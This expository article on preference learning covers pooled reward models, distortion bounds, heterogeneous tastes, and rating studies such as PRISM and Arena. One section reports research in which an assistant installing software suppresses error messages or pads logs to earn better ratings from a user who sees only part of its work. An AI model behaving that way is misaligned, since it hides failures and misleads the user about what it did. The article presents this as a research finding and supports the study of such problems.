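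The simulations also favour the methods because each simulated user judges answers by a fixed rule, which doesn't change with boredom or from one day to the next. Shenfeld and colleagues assigned each of their users two traits from a list, such as a liking for concise answers. The 120 users in Wang and colleagues' largest test were weighted combinations of ten reward models, which is the structure that PReF assumes. Poddar and colleagues used artificial users because large datasets of diverse real preferences did not exist. Shenfeld and colleagues say that a major obstacle is the lack of data in which several people judge the same answers.

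## What theory says comparisons can and cannot reveal

Ratings from more real people would help test these methods, but some facts about users would stay hidden however many comparisons a company collected. Theorists find such limits by assuming unlimited data. If two different populations of users would produce exactly the same comparisons, no training method can distinguish them.

### What a pooled model learns from people who disagree

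Suppose that 60% of users find answer A better than answer B by 2, while the other 40% find it worse by 4. These numbers are gaps in utility, or how much an answer is worth to a user, on the scale of the Bradley–Terry model. The larger group picks A 88% of the time and the smaller group picks it 2% of the time, so A's share of all choices is

$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.018 \approx 0.54.$$

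A pooled model therefore gives A the higher reward. But the average gap is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 4 = -0.4$, so B has the higher average utility. The strength of the minority's preference has little effect on the comparison data, because a user can do no more than pick B every time. If their gap were 8 instead of 4, A's share of the choices would fall by less than one percentage point.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a pooled model learns in general. Its rewards put the answers in the same order as their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another one from the same set of $m$ answers:

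$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

Here $P$ is the share of choices across all users. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below them. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. The result doesn't depend much on how noisy users are. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that each user always picks the answer that is better for her in her circumstances. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Bradley–Terry users and to DPO.

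Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The pooled model learns to leave it out, so low-income students miss information they may need to afford college, even though including it would only give the majority a few more lines to read.

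The Borda count and average utility do rank answers in the same order when each user's utility for an answer is that answer's average plus random variation, and the variation follows the same distribution for every answer. This assumption is plausible when people want the same thing and make occasional mistakes. It fails when one answer divides people more than another, as the Pell Grant does.

The Borda count also depends on which answers people compared. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three answers. One type values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average value. But if the third answer's share of the comparison data rises from 2% to 4% while users' preferences stay the same, the answer that the pooled model ranks highest changes from the second to the first.

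To see how common this is, they estimated rewards from the answers that Americans of different political leanings gave to 1,519 survey questions. Changing how often each option came up for comparison could have altered the Borda ranking in 20% of the questions and the top choice in 9%. These are poll answers rather than ratings of chatbots, but they suggest that the effect can occur with real data as well as invented numbers.

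B may not be the better choice in the first example. A gap of 4 means that a user picks B very reliably. Averaging treats this as a sign that she cares a great deal, but she may only find the difference easy to see. Widely spread slider scores have the same problem.

Shirali and colleagues defend the average on other grounds. Adding a constant to all of one user's rewards changes none of her choices, so they argue that it shouldn't change the ranking produced by a rule for combining users' rewards. They prove that a weighted average meets this requirement and that a rule such as maximising the reward of the worst-off user does not. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

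### How much average utility can be lost

If average utility is the goal, a method's distortion measures how far it can fall short of the best possible result. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines distortion as the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method learns. This ratio is taken in the worst case over all populations of users, so a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of the average utility that was possible.

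Their model gives every user utilities between 0 and 1 and lets her choose with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(k\,(u(y_1) - u(y_2))\big),$$

where $k$ is the same for everybody and sets how reliably people pick the answer they like better. The example above fits this model with $k = 4$ if the majority values A at 0.5 and B at 0, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. Always writing A gives an average utility of 0.3 and always writing B gives 0.4, so choosing A means a ratio of 1.33.

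When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(k) = \frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

which is 1.08 for $k=1$, 2.5 for $k=5$ and 5.0 for $k=10$. The proof constructs a population that hides its favourite answer. With $k = 10$, let just under 5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The few enthusiasts and the many mildly opposed users then cancel out, and every comparison ends 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.048, five times that of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it.

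The problem is smaller when users are noisy. When $k$ is low, the chance of picking an answer rises almost in proportion to how much better it is, so choice frequencies reflect how strongly users feel. This information disappears when $k$ is high, because users pick their favourite almost every time.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, reaches the lower bound. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of head-to-head comparisons, instead of fitting a reward to each answer. Even the permitted policy with the highest average utility can't beat it more than half the time, which limits how much better that policy can be.

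| Method | No limit on leaving the starting model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least $D(k)$ | At least $D(k)$ |
| Nash learning | $D(k)$ | $D(k)$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $k$ when $k$ is large; at most $D(k)^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $k$, or without any bound |

In the exponential case, most comparisons involve a popular answer C, which the starting model almost never writes. A large majority likes C best and A a little, while a tiny minority likes only B. Because of this minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so RLHF gives B a higher reward than A. The KL limit keeps the trained model from writing C, so it writes B instead of A, even though almost nobody wants B.

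These bounds describe worst cases, and this one requires comparisons that include many answers the starting model would rarely write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the starting model. Their bounds also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to the votes of many different users.

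A system can do better if it has some information about its users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed a method that learns one policy for many groups, where a user can belong to several groups. The method still needs only one comparison per user. With enough users, each group's distortion relative to the best single policy for that group is at most $D(k)$, and this distortion approaches 1 when the group's members share a favourite answer.

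The team tested this on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used other ratings to measure utility. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. But the designer has to choose the groups in advance, and groups unrelated to taste don't improve the worst case.

### Whether comparisons reveal individual tastes

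If the groups are not known, a system would have to discover differences in taste from the comparisons themselves. Suppose half of all users like detail, with a weight of 2, and half dislike it equally, with a weight of −2. For any pair of answers, the two halves' preferences cancel out and each answer wins half the time, just as it would if every user chose at random.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this kind of example to prove that single anonymous comparisons can't identify the mix of tastes in a population, even with infinitely many users. They then show that asking each user to pick the best of three answers can. Take three answers with 0, 1 and 2 units of detail. Users who toss a coin pick each one a third of the time. In the divided population, the probabilities are

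| Users | 0 units | 1 unit | 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 2 | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| Weight −2 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Everyone together | 44% | 12% | 44% |

The middle answer is rarely anyone's favourite, and its low share reveals the division.

The general result comes from an econometric theorem. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the answers vary enough in those features, and that extreme tastes aren't too common. It also assumes that users' tastes are unrelated to the prompts and answers they see. This last assumption is reasonable when a company assigns prompts to annotators, but it is doubtful when chatbot users write their own prompts, because people who like detail may also ask different questions.

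Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Models trained on choices between three items predicted the opposite types' choices 58% of the time, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on pairs. Models given the correct types during training reached 76% and 77%. Three-way choices helped, but far less than knowing each user's type. The theorem guarantees only that the distribution of tastes can be learned, and a single three-way choice still reveals little about the person who made it.

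Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that a 50–50 split can mean that everyone chooses at random, that two camps disagree firmly, or that people see no difference but the interface forces them to choose. Anonymous forced choices can't separate these cases. Adding a "no preference" button identifies people who see no difference. Asking the same person the same question again helps identify firm disagreement, because people with firm preferences choose consistently and people who choose at random don't.

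In the example with 60% and 40% of users, two different people disagree 50% of the time, but one person asked twice contradicts herself only 14% of the time. If everybody had the same weak preference for A, both figures would be about 50%. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two figures measures exactly how much of the disagreement is stable. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are related only through her stable taste. Real users may remember what they clicked and repeat it, which would make disagreement look more stable than it is.

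As another remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models to predict a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range can then flag a contested answer. This worked on a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, where the models detected more hidden influences than in either half alone. But without repeated judgements or other information about the raters, a wide range may mean that raters firmly disagree or only that they are inconsistent.

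Knowing which comparisons came from the same person can also improve a single model for everyone. Shirali and colleagues prove that average utility can't be learned from anonymous data. But if the records show which two choices came from the same person, a company can estimate how much the gap in utility between two responses varies across users, and use that to partly correct the DPO loss.

A choice from every type of user on every pair is enough to recover average utility exactly. For one user, the odds of picking A over B are $e^{g}$, where the gap $g$ is her utility for A minus her utility for B. Multiplying these odds across a panel of users gives the odds that all pick A rather than all pick B, $e^{g_1 + g_2 + \dots}$, which depend only on the sum of the gaps. A panel of five with the proportions of the first example has gaps of 2, 2, 2, −4 and −4, which add up to −2. When this panel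 is unanimous, it picks B 7.4 times as often as A, and average utility also favors B.

But only about one in 540 comparisons is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any DPO-style loss guaranteed to find the right policy must discard comparisons that are not unanimous. They suggest learning a separate reward for each type and averaging the rewards, which again requires knowing each type's tastes.

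### How many comparisons one person's taste takes

If a system has a record of who made each choice, it can in principle learn every user's weights. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this requires at least as many varied comparisons from each user as there are features, as well as how often the user would make each choice. In practice the system observes each choice only once, and the resulting noise puts an easily calculated limit on how accurately it can estimate the weights.

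Take a single feature, such as detail, and $n$ comparisons between answers that differ by one unit of it. If the user picks the more detailed answer with probability $p$, each comparison contributes information $p(1-p)$ about her weight. This is the same quantity that PReF adds up when it chooses its questions. It is largest when $p = 1/2$, where it equals $1/4$. The standard error of the estimated weight is one over the square root of the total information, so

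$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{n/4}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The table shows this lower limit next to the figures for a user whose true weight is 1, who picks the more detailed answer 73% of the time:

| Comparisons | Smallest possible standard error | Standard error for a weight of 1 | Typical range of estimates for a weight of 1 (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.92 | −0.8 to 2.8 |
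| 40 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

After six comparisons, the system can't even be confident that she likes detail. The formula is only approximate for so few choices, but the actual uncertainty is hardly smaller. Real answers also differ in many ways at once, so the system has to estimate every weight from the same six choices.

Two things can reduce the error. Answers that differ by more than one unit are more informative, up to the point where the choice becomes obvious. A system can also start from what other users like. Suppose users' weights for detail vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best estimate for a new user then gives her own six choices a weight of at most 27% and the population average the rest. After 40 choices her own data count for at most 71%. Early personalisation of this kind therefore consists mostly of treating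 her like everyone else. (How stable people's weights are in real ratings is a separate matter, which only data can settle.)

### Choices that a user regrets

Everything so far assumes that people choose what is better for them, apart from noise. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) drops this assumption. It compares a user of an online platform to a guest who empties a bowl of crisps but would have preferred the host to take it away. A well-meaning host who sees the empty bowl as a request for more and refills it makes things worse for the guest.

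In their model, a user looks at one item after another. Each item is worth $v$ on average to her reflective side, and her time is worth $W$ per item elsewhere. After each item she still wants more with probability $q$. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. But with probability $p$, an item appeals to her impulsive side, and she moves on to the next without deciding whether to stop. Her expected session length $T$ and expected utility $U$ are

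$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad U = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted. The second covers those she looked at after she would have liked to stop.

Let $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$. With no impulsive appeal ($p = 0$), the user looks at 5 items and gains 5. If the platform raises $p$ to 0.8, she looks at 9 items and gains only 1. At $p = 5/6$ she looks at 10 items and gains nothing, and above that she stays away. A platform that gradually increases $p$ therefore sees sessions lengthen until she suddenly quits. If the platform instead keeps $p = 0$ and improves its content so that $q$ rises to 0.9, she also looks at 10 items, but gains 10. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish this improvement from raising $p$ to 5/6.

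Impulsive appeal isn't always harmful in the model. If livelier items are also more valuable, utility can rise with session length at first and fall later. A platform then needs other evidence, such as a survey, to find the turning point.

The model describes session length, a behavioural signal, and applies to ratings only if ratings are impulsive too. Comparing two answers makes the user stop and judge, which scrolling doesn't, so her choice may be closer to her considered view. But she usually chooses right after reading the answers, when the tenant who wants her deposit back is most tempted by the angrier letter.

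### Raters who see only part of the work

Even a careful user can misjudge an answer if she can't see how the system produced it. A chatbot may read web pages or run programs, and the user sees only what it reports. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value to the user and $o$ the part she saw. She forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what happened and rates the result by the value she expects:

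$$\sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

If the user sees everything, unlimited comparisons reveal $G$ up to a constant, and the policy with the best ratings is also the best for her. If she sees only part, training favours whatever looks best to her.

Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. When the log shows no error, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped a step or hid a failure. If she is too trusting, the assistant gets better ratings by suppressing errors. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message in the log. A user who is too suspicious assumes nothing happened, so the assistant gets better ratings by printing long logs that she would rather not read.

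Lang and colleagues prove that there are only two ways a policy can look better than the truly best one but be worse, provided that what happened fully determines what the user sees. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals the user's average overestimation minus her average underestimation. For a worse policy to look better, this gap must be larger than it is for the best policy. Either the user overestimates more, which they call deceptive inflation, or she underestimates less because the policy has made its work more visible in a way that leaves her worse off, which they call overjustification. Neither requires an intention to deceive. The result also applies to DPO.

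A designer who knew exactly what the user saw and believed could correct for some of this. In four small simulations, training that took the user's beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three, while ordinary training never did. But if two outcomes always look the same to the user, her choices depend only on their average value, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. One outcome could be excellent and the other terrible, and no number of comparisons would reveal it. When no such ambiguity exists, small errors in the designer's assumptions about the user's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

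### When ratings are a sound target

Maximising a user's ratings therefore serves her if she can see what matters about an answer, or has accurate beliefs about what she can't see, and if she would stand by her judgement later. The reward also has to reflect her own taste or that of people who want the same thing, and the trained model has to keep producing text similar to what people rated. A request to shorten her own email comes close to meeting these conditions, but a question about whether to sell her house doesn't, because she can't check the reasoning.

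A defender of ratings can reply that the alternatives are worse. A rating, though flawed, is the user's own opinion. If a company trains on some measure of benefit instead, its designers decide what is good for her, and they know less about her life than she does. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the reflective side's point of view as an assumption and don't show that this side is the real user. Someone who enjoys a long, pointless conversation with a chatbot after work may have nothing to regret, and a designer who shortens it is imposing their own taste. Measures of benefit are also open to reward hacking, as ratings are.

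This is a good argument against overruling users, but a weaker one for relying on their first click. Asking the tenant again after a month, or showing her what the assistant did before she rates it, also respects her authority. If a system hid an error from her, she never approved of the error. Her authority also doesn't extend to other users. In a pooled model, the 40% who strongly prefer B get A because other people chose it. Shirali and colleagues recommend averaging users' rewards, but they consider how to combine them a social and political choice, and they advise against treating the trained model as representing what its users collectively want.

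## What stored ratings show about stated priorities and personal taste

Chen and colleagues used PRISM to check whether people's ratings match their stated priorities. For seven of the qualities in the survey, they compared these priorities with the ratings that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 answers to opening prompts.

### What the ratings rewarded

Some people score everything generously, and some prompts are easy to answer well. Chen and colleagues removed both influences by comparing only answers that the same person had rated for the same prompt. For each conversation, they modelled the score of answer $j$ as

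$$s_j = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{j,1} + \dots + \beta_{12} x_{j,12} + m_j + d_j + e_j.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the general level of scores in the conversation, which reflects both the prompt and the rater's generosity. The terms $m_j$ and $d_j$ account for which model wrote the answer and where the answer appeared on the screen, and $e_j$ is what remains unexplained. Each $x_{j,k}$ measures one feature of the text. Its weight $\beta_k$ is the number of points on the 100-point slider that an answer gains when it has one standard deviation more of that feature than the other answers in the conversation.

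Seven of the twelve features were rough text measures of the qualities in the survey. The team measured safety, for example, by counting cautious phrases such as "be careful", and factual and informative content by counting numbers and capitalised words. The other five features measured things the survey hadn't asked about.

| Feature of the text | Quality it stood for | Points per standard deviation |
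|---|---|---|
| Length | Not in the survey | 5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Not in the survey | 1.93 |
| No broken-off or repeated text | Fluency | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the user's self-description | Values | 0.83 |
| Phrases that introduce viewpoints | Diversity of views | 0.65 |
| Positive sentiment | Not in the survey | 0.19 |
| Praise or validation phrases | Not in the survey | 0.09 |
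| Cautious phrases | Safety | 0.05 |
| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | Not in the survey | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, although nobody had asked participants about it. Participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average, but cautious phrases had almost no weight. Together with the model and the position, the twelve features explained about a quarter of the variation in scores within a conversation, so they don't account for most of what made people prefer one answer to another.

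Most of the answers were very short, so a longer one may contain something that a shorter one leaves out. The weight on length therefore doesn't show that padding fooled people. A short answer is also more likely to omit something important when the prompt is long or the topic is controversial, and the weight was higher in both cases (by 1.38 points per standard deviation of prompt length and by 1.68 points for controversial topics). However, participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative, and the text can't show whether the extra words were true.

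### Priorities and perceptions

If people know what they want, those who care most about safety should reward it more than others. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting the weight on each quality $k$ vary by person, as $\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$, where $S_{ik}$ is the importance participant $i$ gave to quality $k$ relative to the other qualities in her own survey. They used relative importance because most people put helpfulness and factuality near the top of the scale. A positive $\gamma_k$ means people who give a quality higher priority also reward it more.

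For the text measures, the average $\gamma$ was 0.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. People who ranked safety first gave hardly any more credit for cautious phrases than people who ranked it last.

The result changed when Chen and colleagues used other people's perceptions instead. They took half of the participants and used those people's judgements of their favourite opening answers to calculate how safe, creative or helpful they found each of the 21 models. In the other half, people who gave a quality higher priority gave higher scores to the models that the first half had found strong on it, and the average $\gamma$ rose to 0.93 (standard error 0.23).

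This could have reflected a liking for good models in general, because participants who found a model safe also tended to find it helpful and creative. Across models, perceptions of different qualities had an average correlation of 0.92. To check, the team matched each priority with perceptions of the wrong quality, such as safety with creativity, and the average $\gamma$ dropped to −0.06. When they instead removed each model's overall reputation from the perceptions, $\gamma$ fell to 0.29 but remained clearly above zero. People's priorities were therefore related to specific qualities, but only weakly, since even 0.93 points is small on a 100-point slider.

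A mismatch between the survey and the text measures explains more of this pattern than poor self-knowledge does. The number of cautious phrases in an answer had almost no relation to how safe participants found it (−0.01, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match), and the number of facts and figures had almost none to how factual it seemed (0.01). Someone who wants safe answers therefore has no reason to reward cautious phrases. If poor self-knowledge were the only cause, people's priorities would have failed to predict their ratings under either measure.

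But a model's reputation also averages many people's judgements, which removes a lot of noise, while the text measures describe single answers. Chen and colleagues also tried an intermediate measure that combined all twelve text features according to how well they predicted perceptions. Its $\gamma$ was 0.42, and its difference from the reputation measure was not statistically significant in a direct comparison. Some of the gap between 0.09 and 0.93 may therefore come from averaging.

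The weights on length also changed with the request. A single survey answer can't capture a preference for a long answer about immigration and a short one about boiling eggs.

### Requests and reasons

Some participants asked for shorter or longer answers in their written comments, which provided information about their taste in length that the survey didn't. The more often a person had asked for shorter answers in her other conversations, the less she rewarded length. Someone who asked for this every time would have an estimated weight on length 6.16 points below that of someone who never mentioned it, enough to cancel the average reward for length. The link was weaker but still clear when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations (3.50 points). After they accounted for the comments, people's relative priorities in the survey added no detectable information about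 how much they rewarded length.

So people can describe their tastes usefully, at least about something as concrete as length, but the evidence has gaps. The search rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader would have found in the comments. Comments from the same conversation showed no detectable link with the weight on length, which is odd if both reflect the same taste. And a person who complains about long answers has already seen some, so her request, unlike the survey answers, isn't a preference stated in advance.

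Participants' reasons for their choices matched how they perceived the chosen answer well, but hardly matched its measured features. If a company asks users why they chose an answer, many will say it was informative, even if its length made it seem so. These replies may be sincere, but the company can't use them to learn which features of the text lead to higher ratings.

### Emails and short stories

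In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher conclusion about how well people know what they want. They asked 50 people who handle email at work to imagine being a project manager at a technology company. Sixteen descriptions of incoming requests covered every combination of urgent or not urgent, laborious or easy to answer, more or less important sender, and routine or new. Each participant saw 15 pairs and, in each pair, chose the email for which they would rather have an AI draft the reply.

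Effort drove the choices, with a correlation of 0.60 with how strongly people wanted AI help across the 16 emails, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. But when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06, and effort second, with 2.18. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences.

That is too strong, because ranks of 2.06 and 2.18 are almost a tie. The survey also asked how important each factor was for "an email worth drafting", without mentioning AI, and listed urgency first. An urgent email may well be worth answering first, whoever writes the reply. Participants could have ranked urgency highest for that reason and still known they wanted help with the laborious ones.

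The team also measured how much accuracy a system would lose if it were designed around the survey. A rule based on the stated ranks predicted 57.7% of the 750 choices. A rule that weighted all four factors equally predicted 58.9%, and one based on the choices themselves predicted 61.3%. However, the rank-based rule gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%, a much bigger difference than the near-tie in the ranks justifies. The choice-based rule also had an advantage, because its weights came from the same choices it predicted.

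Participants' written explanations are better evidence of limited insight. Urgency was the most common reason they gave immediately after a choice. It appeared in 20% of explanations but had no measurable effect on their choices. In reflections at the end of the study, 66% of participants mentioned it. Lai and colleagues take this increase as a sign that people rebuild their reasons in hindsight. But the reflections also contained almost three times as many reasons each, so urgency's share of all the reasons rose only from 20% to 23%. Nobody in the study had a real deadline, and urgency might have mattered more if they had.

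*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) compared stated and actual preferences in fiction and poetry. Sixty readers first answered a survey about their reading habits, favourite genres and what they valued in a text, such as rich characters or a surprising plot. Each reader then saw 100 pairs of passages of about 150 words and chose the one they preferred in each pair. Three readers judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance (0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

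A reward model trained on 90 of a reader's own choices predicted 75.8% of the remaining ten. Models that used the survey answers reached 62% to 63% at best. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use. They suggest that the survey may have missed what mattered, 60 readers may have been too few to learn from, or the answers may have contradicted the choices.

The 75.8% figure is too high, though, because the team tested each personal model ten times during training, on the same ten pairs, and kept the best result. A program that guessed at random, independently each time, would average 74% on its best score out of ten. A real model's successive guesses are similar to each other, so the inflation must be smaller, but the published figures don't show how much smaller. The same problem affects the finding that 15 choices were enough to reach about 70%.

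Logistic regression, a simpler method, didn't involve this selection. Trained on a reader's own choices, it predicted about 62% of choices, no better than the best model based on the survey. This doesn't show that the survey answers helped, because the survey-based model also learned what readers liked in general, and the team reports no version of it without those answers. The survey and the choices did agree for one cluster, in which all nine readers said they liked crime, mysteries and thrillers, and their choices favoured suspense.

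### Predicting a person's next choice

A company that can predict which answer each person will prefer may not need to understand why. Chen and colleagues tested such predictions in PRISM by hiding one conversation at a time and predicting how the participant had ordered the answers in it. A pooled model that used the text features and which model wrote each answer got 65.8% of pairs right. The team then added different kinds of information about the participant.

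| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add comments about length and formatting from other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
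| Add the person's liking for particular models | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Adding the best personal information corrected about one prediction in 770. Improving the pooled model, without using any information about the individual, helped more than eight times as much.

The same ratings suggest that people's tastes differ. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each weight varied between people. For length, the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17, both measured relative to how widely each person spread their scores. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers. People also differed in how much they disliked refusals and liked lists.

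The team could not tell which participants were in the 9%. They estimated each person's weights twice, from two random halves of that person's conversations, and the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. In simulations where people really differed by the estimated amount, the correlation for length was still only 0.04, because about three conversations are far too few to measure a person's taste. This matches the calculation for six comparisons, where the error was almost as large as the weight. The estimate of how much people differ is also uncertain, since a method with fewer statistical assumptions gave an interval for length that included zero.

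### A larger estimate from Arena

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, report a much larger benefit from knowing the user. They used 128,317 English-language comparisons from Arena, the public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, declare a tie or reject both. A language model scored the factual accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10. The team then estimated how much an answer $y$ is worth to user $i$. Leaving out the terms that depend on the prompt, and one for the answer's position, their formula is

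$$V_i(y) = \sum_k (\beta_k + \nu_{ik})\, x_k(y) + \delta_{m(y)} - a_i\, L(y).$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the average taste for feature $k$, and $\nu_{ik}$ is how much user $i$'s taste differs from that average. In the full formula, the features include some properties of the model, such as whether it reasons before answering. The term $\delta_m$ is the general appeal of the model that wrote the answer. $L$ is the loss from inaccuracy, and $a_i$ is how much user $i$ minds it.

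The team treated each vote as coming from a different person, so they could estimate how widely tastes vary but not what any particular user likes. They inferred this variation from how the chances of choosing either answer, or rejecting both, changed with the answers' features. The option to reject both helps, much as best-of-three choices do in Chidambaram and colleagues' theorem.

Accuracy mattered most to users. A typical user preferred an answer scored 7 for accuracy to an otherwise identical one scored 3 in 73% of cases. An answer one standard deviation longer was preferred to an equally accurate one 60% of the time. Tastes in style varied widely. Tables were popular on average, but 42% of users preferred answers without them, and 46% disliked emoji. About 9% preferred shorter answers, the same share as the PRISM figures imply. An estimated 16% gave no weight to accuracy, although this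 figure depends on the team's assumption that nobody prefers wrong answers.

The team then simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from these estimates. For each of 4,916 prompts, a program could choose among answers from ten models. The team compared each choice with the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average value.

- When the program chose the answer that was best for the average user, its predicted win rate was 54%. For most prompts it simply chose Gemini's answer.
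- When it also had the user's exact tastes, the win rate was 65%.
- When it had to learn the tastes from 40 simulated comparisons, the win rate was 60%. This closed 58% of the gap in average value between choosing for the average user and choosing with exact tastes. Ten comparisons closed 29% of it.

Part of the benefit came from having ten answers to choose from. When all ten came from Gemini, choosing by the user's tastes still won 61% of the time. Generating ten answers and discarding nine takes a lot of compute. When the program instead used the prompt and tastes learned from 40 comparisons to pick a model before seeing any answers, it won only 54% of the time.

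Describing the user's tastes in Gemini's prompt worked better, with a predicted win rate of 68%. But 42% of the gain in value came from adding links for users who like them, and the formula counts a link whether or not it works. If links were worth nothing, the predicted win rate would be 61%. The choices based on users' exact tastes also went to less capable models, which averaged 63 on a benchmark index, compared with 70 for Gemini. An answer can therefore suit a user's taste better even if it comes from a model that is worse at difficult tasks.

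### Why the two estimates differ

The gain of 0.13 points in PRISM and the rise from 54% to 65% in Arena measure different things. In PRISM, personal information could help only by reversing the predicted order of two answers. This happens mainly when the pooled model rates them as nearly equal, and people's choices between such answers are hard to predict. In the Arena simulation, the program could choose from ten answers the one that best suited the user, so even moderate differences in taste matter more.

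The simulated program also had information that a real company lacks. For the 65% figure, it had each user's exact tastes. Even when it had to learn them, it started with the correct distribution, and the simulated users always chose according to the formula. PRISM participants, by contrast, were real people with only a few conversations each.

The two studies also tested their results differently. Chen and colleagues checked their predictions against scores that people had given. Fradkin and colleagues collected no new votes from people. They used the same formula to choose the answers and to calculate how often users would prefer them, so an error in the formula would lower the win rate in a trial with real users but could not lower the predicted win rate.

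The most serious doubt about the Arena estimate is whether users' tastes last. Since the team treated every vote as a separate user, they couldn't distinguish a person who always likes long answers from one who wanted a long answer that day. In their simulations, they assumed that all of the variation was lasting. In PRISM, the weight on length varied as much between one person's conversations as between people. Nearly all of the variation in the weight on similarity to the prompt was between conversations. If Arena users are similar, a history of past choices would be considerably less useful than the simulations suggest.

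PRISM probably understates the value of personalisation for today's chatbots, because its short answers left little room for tables, headings or links. Answers in the Arena data averaged 800 tokens, and users disagreed most about features that short answers rarely contain. The PRISM result is good evidence that a handful of short conversations is not enough, but it doesn't rule out larger gains from long histories and varied answers.

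### Statistical control for style

If votes reward length and formatting, a ranking of models based on votes will favour those that write long, heavily formatted answers. Style control is a statistical correction for this. It adds the differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, \Delta_f\Big)$$

$\theta$ is the strength of each model, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two answers in style feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is how much voters reward that feature. The corrected ranking uses only $\theta$, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same style. For example, suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with another model, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. If $\gamma$ for length is 0.249, the value Arena published in 2024, the corrected win rate is 54%.

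Arena has shown the corrected ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). The correction covers length and the numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. *RSI Arena* also estimated the weight on length from two new sets of votes and got 0.17 and 0.39. Both estimates had wide margins of error and were consistent with Arena's value, so a small set of votes isn't enough to determine precisely how much to correct for length.

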